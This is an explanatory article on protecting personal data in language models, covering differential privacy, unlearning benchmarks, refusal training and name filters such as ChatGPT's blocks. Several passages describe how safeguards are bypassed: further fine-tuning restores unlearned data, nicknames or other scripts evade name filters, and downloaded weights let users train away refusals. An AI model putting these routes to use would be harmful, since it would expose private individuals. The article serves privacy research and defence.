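VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence, but Odile's number may be in several. For a fact in k sequences, the budget grows to k × ε, and δ grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). Suppose that a model trained without any of those sequences would produce her ten-digit number once in 10 billion attempts. With ε = 2 and VaultGemma's δ, the guarantee allows the following:

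| Sequences with her number | Total budget | Factor | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | No limit |

The protection is excellent if her number appears in one training sequence, but with ten, training can multiply the chance of a correct guess by up to e²⁰, and the guarantee is close to worthless. It fails sooner if the number is partly predictable. If the model can work out the first six digits from her town, a blind guess at the rest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and with five sequences the guarantee no longer sets any limit.

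In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single training sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

An independent test confirmed that a model trained with differential privacy can still memorize repeated text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The published examples include computer code and a file's checksum, so the rate doesn't apply directly to phone numbers. The researchers also sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and two answers matched real people. Without the training data,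 they couldn't tell whether the model had memorized those details.

The obvious fix is to make the person the unit, so that D′ leaves out all of that person's text at once. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests this approach, which suits a company that knows which customer wrote which message. It works poorly for a web crawl, where nobody has sorted the text by author. It also protects people's information only in text they wrote themselves. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial data, notes that user-level protection can still let a secret leak. Odile's number is in directories that other people compiled and perhaps in her customers' emails. To treat all of these as one unit, a developer would have to find every passage about her, which would create a file on her that she would not want to exist.

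#### Protection beyond the proof

The guarantee describes the worst case, and real attacks may be much less successful. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave four small models the text before each detail and asked for the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 reproduced 88.1% of the details that appeared ten times.

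Clipping alone helped some models when details were repeated only a few times, but Llama 3.2 still reproduced every detail that had 50 copies. When the researchers also added noise, with ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any detail in 9,600 tests. For a detail with 50 copies, the total privacy budget would be 250, which is too large for a meaningful formal guarantee, so the protection comes from the noise's practical effect. The researchers allowed only ten random attempts per detail, and an attacker with more might still succeed.

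VaultGemma, one of the four models, reproduced 45.8% of the details with 50 copies after ordinary fine-tuning, because its guarantee doesn't cover data added later. A company that fine-tunes VaultGemma on customer emails would have to use private training for that step too.

The protection lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, about what random guessing would achieve. Gemma 2 lost less, falling from 87% to 74%.

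#### More false statements

Noise also makes models less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write articles on science topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without noise. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the Wikipedia articles.

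In another experiment, GPT-2 was trained on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without the noise that differential privacy adds, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between the capital of a small country and a person's phone number if both are equally rare in the training data.

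A model that hasn't learned a fact may still answer questions about it. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added in private training spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. A privately trained chatbot would therefore be less likely to give a stranger Odile's number, but it might give out someone else's instead unless it is also trained to say when it doesn't know.

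## Removing or blocking personal data after training

If a developer learns after release that its model gives out Odile Brannock's phone number, it is too late to use masking or differential privacy on that model, because both work before or during training. The developer can try to remove the number from the weights, or leave the weights unchanged and block the number from reaching users.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call the first aim removal and the second suppression, and argue that confusing them leads people to expect too much of either. A model has no entry for Odile that an engineer could look up and erase. Each aim can succeed without the other. A model trained without her directory entries might still guess her email address, and a chatbot with a good filter can withhold a number still stored in its weights.

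*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by the part of the system they change. Some change the question before it reaches the model, and others change how software turns the model's probabilities into words. Neither kind changes the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can recover the information immediately. Only further training or retraining from scratch changes the weights.

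### Training again without the data

The cleanest method is to delete Odile's entries from the training text and train a new model. Researchers call this the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues qualify that label because retraining directly targets only information that is visible in the training text. Unwanted information may still be latent in the new model's weights or appear in its answers. The developer also has to find every passage first. If it finds only eight of ten directory pages, the new model still trains on the other two.

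Retraining is also very expensive. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, 84% of them from private individuals. At that rate, a model developer would receive more than 60 requests an hour. It could only collect them and leave the data out of its next model, while the current one stayed in use. Some designs reduce the work by training separate parts of a system on separate slices of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part. Faster methods with mathematical guarantees also exist, but according to Bogen and colleagues, researchers developed nearly all of them for models that sort inputs into categories, not for models that write text.

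### Unlearning step by step

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A common method, gradient difference, is ordinary fine-tuning with the goal reversed for part of the data:

1. Assemble a forget set F, such as questions about Odile's phone number with the correct answers, and a retain set R of text that the model should still handle well.
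2. Compute the model's average loss on each set, L_F and L_R. The loss on a memorized number is low.
3. Combine the two into one score, J = L_F − λ × L_R, where λ sets how much the retained text counts.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that raises J. The correct digits become less probable, while the second term keeps the loss on the retained text down.
5. Repeat until the model stops giving the number, and stop before its other abilities suffer.

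Without the second term, the method is plain gradient ascent, which can ruin a model because the loss has no upper limit. Ideally, the ascent stops when the loss on the number reaches that of a model that never saw it, which is about 33 bits for ten random digits.

Nobody can check this directly for a large commercial model, because no version retrained without the data exists. Benchmarks use invented people and small models instead. TOFU, one of the most widely used, has 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on all of them and make it unlearn some, then train a second model without those authors. They compare how strongly each model prefers correct answers to wrong ones. A statistical test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models behaved alike, and unlearning passes if that probability is above 0.1.

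*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists results for seven methods on Llama 3, using a statistical test that compares two models on a set of questions. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method, which finds and removes the part of the weights tied to the targeted facts, passed, with a p-value of 0.257. Gradient difference, one of the methods that failed, had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵. A pass means that the test couldn't tell the two models apart on those questions, which is weaker than showing that the facts are gone.

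### Benchmarks on personal data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 methods on real email addresses. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Enron emails and some news articles, then applied each method and counted how often the model gave the right address. They asked for the addresses directly, with worked examples in the prompt, and after a short round of further training. The last column shows how well the model answered questions about the news articles, which it was supposed to remember.

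| Model | Asked directly | With examples | After further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.2% | 0.4% | 53.1% | 27.6 |
| Training to prefer a substitute answer | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
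| Scrambling the model's inner layers (RMU) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient difference appeared to work when the model was asked directly, but after further training the model gave 53.1% of the addresses, nearly as many as if nothing had been unlearned. The retrained model gave 13.1%, presumably by guessing from the way Enron built its addresses, so most of the other 40 percentage points came from memory. RMU came close to the retrained model but ruined the answers about news.

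Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that most methods change the last layers of the network and leave the middle ones largely unchanged. When they forced changes at several depths, the rate after further training fell to 30.4%, with less damage than RMU caused, but this was still more than twice the retrained model's rate.

Hu and colleagues reached a similar result with 400 invented people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. After one variant of gradient ascent, the model gave no postcodes when asked, but auditors who had the weights recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. The same audit got nothing useful from a model that had never seen the data. The postcode figure is based on only five of the invented people, but the auditors also recovered much of the information about the other three attributes. One method resisted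 the audit better, although the auditors' best guesses were still closer to the true postcodes than random guesses were.

Some tests detect memorized data without extracting it. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearned models could pick the correct value of a personal detail from four options. A Llama model still chose correctly 95% to 98% of the time after the three unlearning methods that left it usable, compared with 11% for a model trained without the data. This may be enough for someone conducting surveillance to identify a person's address from a short list.

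They also ran 20 published methods on three models that worked as agents, and none demonstrably removed the data. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the model no longer completed its steps reliably, though the Llama model had already failed on about half its queries before any method was applied. A different method ranked first on each model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that privacy rankings change with the data, the model and the attack. A developer therefore can't assume that the method that ranked first in someone else's benchmark will work best on its own model.

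Developers could at least prioritize the personal data that would do the most harm if leaked. *UnPII* (2026) describes a method that weights each personal detail by the risk of exposing it, alone or together with others. On 1,700 artificial items, the method gave modest gains, up to 11.8% in accuracy, and added an average overhead of 27.5% to fine-tuning.

### How forgotten details return

Further training can unintentionally restore information that a model had unlearned. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), unlearning news articles made a model worse at answering questions in general. When the researchers trained it on unrelated instructions to repair this, it also regained its knowledge of the articles.

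Later training can also expose details that had seemed safe. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that email addresses they couldn't extract at one stage became extractable after the model trained on other people's addresses. This accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. Overlapping text seems to be the cause. When they removed passages that shared names with 177 such addresses from the later training data, all but ten of the addresses stopped appearing. A company that finds no personal data in a model's output and then fine-tunes the model on new customer emails needs to test it again, including for the old data.

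Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Four bits allow only 16 values, and rounding to the nearest one can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions of unlearned models stayed closer to the uncompressed models than 4-bit versions did. The effects of gradient ascent, an unlearning method, appeared to last even after 4-bit compression, but methods like it can score well on forgetting by damaging the model.

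The evidence on whether compression restores forgotten data is mixed, but further training is the bigger threat. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method whose results mostly held after 4-bit compression. Recall of facts from the forgotten news articles rose by about nine points, while recall from forgotten books fell by five. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that compression, reworded questions and examples all failed to bring anything back in a model whose accuracy had dropped to zero. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone restored little personal data.

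Unlearning in one language can also fail to remove data in another. Lizzo and Heck removed invented facts from Llama 3 in English. The model then passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Their study mainly covers one method, and facts learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from details learned in pre-training. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports almost perfect recall in Chinese, Korean and German after unlearning in English. But English recall had fallen only to between 87% and 92%, so the unlearning had barely worked in any of these languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning in several languages at once was more effective, including in languages left out of the process.

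### Editing particular neurons

Instead of slightly retraining the whole network, a developer can look for the parts that store a personal detail. *DEPN* (2023) estimates how much each neuron contributes to producing a private string, then sets the output of the top contributors to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. According to the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), this cut the risk of leakage by almost 40% in BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018. Fine-tuning with differential privacy protected better but needed far more computation.

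The approach scales poorly because erasing more data means switching off more neurons, which hurts the model's other abilities and weakens the privacy gain. Yu and colleagues tested 20 methods, including later editing methods, and found none that removed the data.

### When one person's removal exposes another

Even exact removal can expose other people's data. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each in a single place, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced from the training data, and fine-tuned the original model again on what was left. The same prompts then produced new addresses, and it took four rounds until no more appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Control runs without deletions ruled out chance differences between training runs as the cause.

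The newly exposed addresses had already been more predictable to the first model than the ones that were never exposed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues had described the same pattern in image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). Removing the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 training images should have made their membership inference attack about 15 times less successful, but the improvement was only about twofold. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) reports the effect in a small language model.

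Approximate unlearning can also suppress personal data it did not target. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a fifth of the Enron email addresses, the model stopped giving out the others too, probably because the training made it less likely to give any email address. But after further training, the untargeted addresses came back at the same rate as the targeted ones, 53.3%.

So if a developer deletes Odile's number at her request, a stranger's number could become easier to extract. This risk is a reason to test the whole model again after a batch of deletions, but it doesn't justify refusing her request.

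### Refusals and filters

A developer can also train the model to decline to answer. *Learning to Refuse* (2024) teaches a model to answer questions about a chosen person with an apology that repeats the person's name. This changes the weights, but mainly makes one answer more likely than another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, training a model to say "I don't know" made it leak slightly more. Hu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model's error on birth years was 82% when they asked normally but 3% when they audited the weights.

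Filters sit outside the model, and an input filter acts on the question. In the K-Bench tests, one method scrambled the input the model received when a question concerned people whose data was meant to be removed. This reduced leakage to almost nothing, and on two of the three models the method scored about as well as retraining. But the researchers specified exactly which questions concerned those people, so the result is the best case. A real product would have to identify those questions itself, and would sometimes miss one or block a harmless question.

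An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Yu and colleagues tried one on an agent that looked up personal records in a database. The share of final answers containing the protected detail fell from 83% to 46%. The detail still appeared somewhere in the agent's work in 86% of cases, as often as without the filter, usually in the record it had fetched. Products that show users the agent's intermediate steps or keep them in logs can therefore still expose the detail.

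Unlike unlearning, filters can at least cover information that was never in the weights, such as a page that a chatbot finds while answering. In the same study, standard unlearning tests detected no personal details in a Llama model that had them only in its prompt or database, yet the agent disclosed them on 22% to 86% of queries. Odile would need a filter, or the choir's cooperation, to keep Thursday's concert out of an answer.

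### Blocking by name

The simplest filter looks for a person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever certain names came up. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. According to TechSpot, he threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter his name. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps and not the API that other companies use, so the filter was in the product and the model itself was unchanged.

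The block affected everyone with the same name. "David Mayer" also triggered the error, and 404 Media reported that nobody could tell which David Mayer was the reason for it. Typing the name anywhere in a chat ended the conversation, so ChatGPT couldn't have corrected another David Mayer's cover letter. Adding a town or an employer to the rule would exempt most other people with the name, but would also let through questions that omit those details.

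People can also get past an exact-match filter without trying. A filter for "Odile Brannock" won't catch "the piano restorer in Saltmere", a nickname, or her name in Cyrillic letters. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) suggests filters that recognize other ways of referring to a person. Those need software that understands context, which misses some references and wrongly flags other text. de Bourcy and colleagues warn that OpenAI's detector can miss references that rely on titles and can mask public bodies or ordinary nouns when the context is ambiguous. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests models with questions that can be answered only by combining several pieces of evidence, and a name filter has nothing to match in such a question.

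Blocking her phone number instead of her name would avoid most of these problems, because other people with her name don't share the number and it is written the same way in most languages. But the company would have to store the number, as OpenAI does with verified details in its blocklist. A list of people who wanted to be hard to find, along with the details they wanted hidden, would be valuable to thieves. The company could store a scrambled code for each number instead, but there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a thief could try them all unless the scrambling depends on a secret key stored elsewhere.

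Blocking a name can also reveal information about the person. Reporters compiled a list of blocked names by finding which ones caused errors in ChatGPT, and several belonged to people who had complained about ChatGPT. A former partner who gets an error only for Odile's name can infer that she has probably asked for protection.

### Downloaded weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the developer's filters or system prompt. The model's tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but the user can train it away. If the developer applies unlearning before release, the downloaded model keeps its effects, along with the weakness that Chen and colleagues measured. They point out that the same risk arises when customers fine-tune a hosted model through a company's service, though there the company can screen the training data and close the account.

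Retraining without the passages is the only option that further training can't simply reverse, because the new weights never contained them. It protects Odile only from people who use the new model, since every copy of an earlier published version still contains her number. For open-weight models, the timing of removal therefore matters more than the method. A company that runs its own chatbot can block the number today and leave it out of the next training run, but a developer that publishes weights has to finish both removal and testing before releasing them.

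| Option | What changes | Evidence on personal data | Cost | Does it hold for open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | All the weights | Almost no leakage when asked directly, 13% after further training, much of it probably guesses; can expose other people | Very high, so developers would batch requests | Yes for the new model, no for copies of older ones |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights, often mainly the last layers | Best usable methods: under 1% when asked directly, over 50% after further training | Low to moderate; some methods damage the model | Weakly, because users can train it further |
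| Scrambling inner layers | The weights at greater depth | 0% when asked directly, 18% after further training | Heavy loss of other abilities | Better than other unlearning, but not fully |
| Editing neurons | A few selected neurons | Almost 40% less leakage in one small, old model | Low, but rises with each deletion | Doubtful, and little tested |
| Training to refuse | The weights, mainly the preferred answer | Often as much leakage as before once the question changes | Low; may block useful answers | No |
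| Input filter | The product only | Near zero when it knows exactly whom to protect | Low computation; needs a list of people | No |
| Output filter | The product only | Halved leakage in one agent's final answers, but not in its intermediate steps | Low computation; needs the details it blocks | No |
| Blocking a name | The product only | Stopped exact names in ChatGPT, including those of namesakes | Very low; misses descriptions and nicknames | No |
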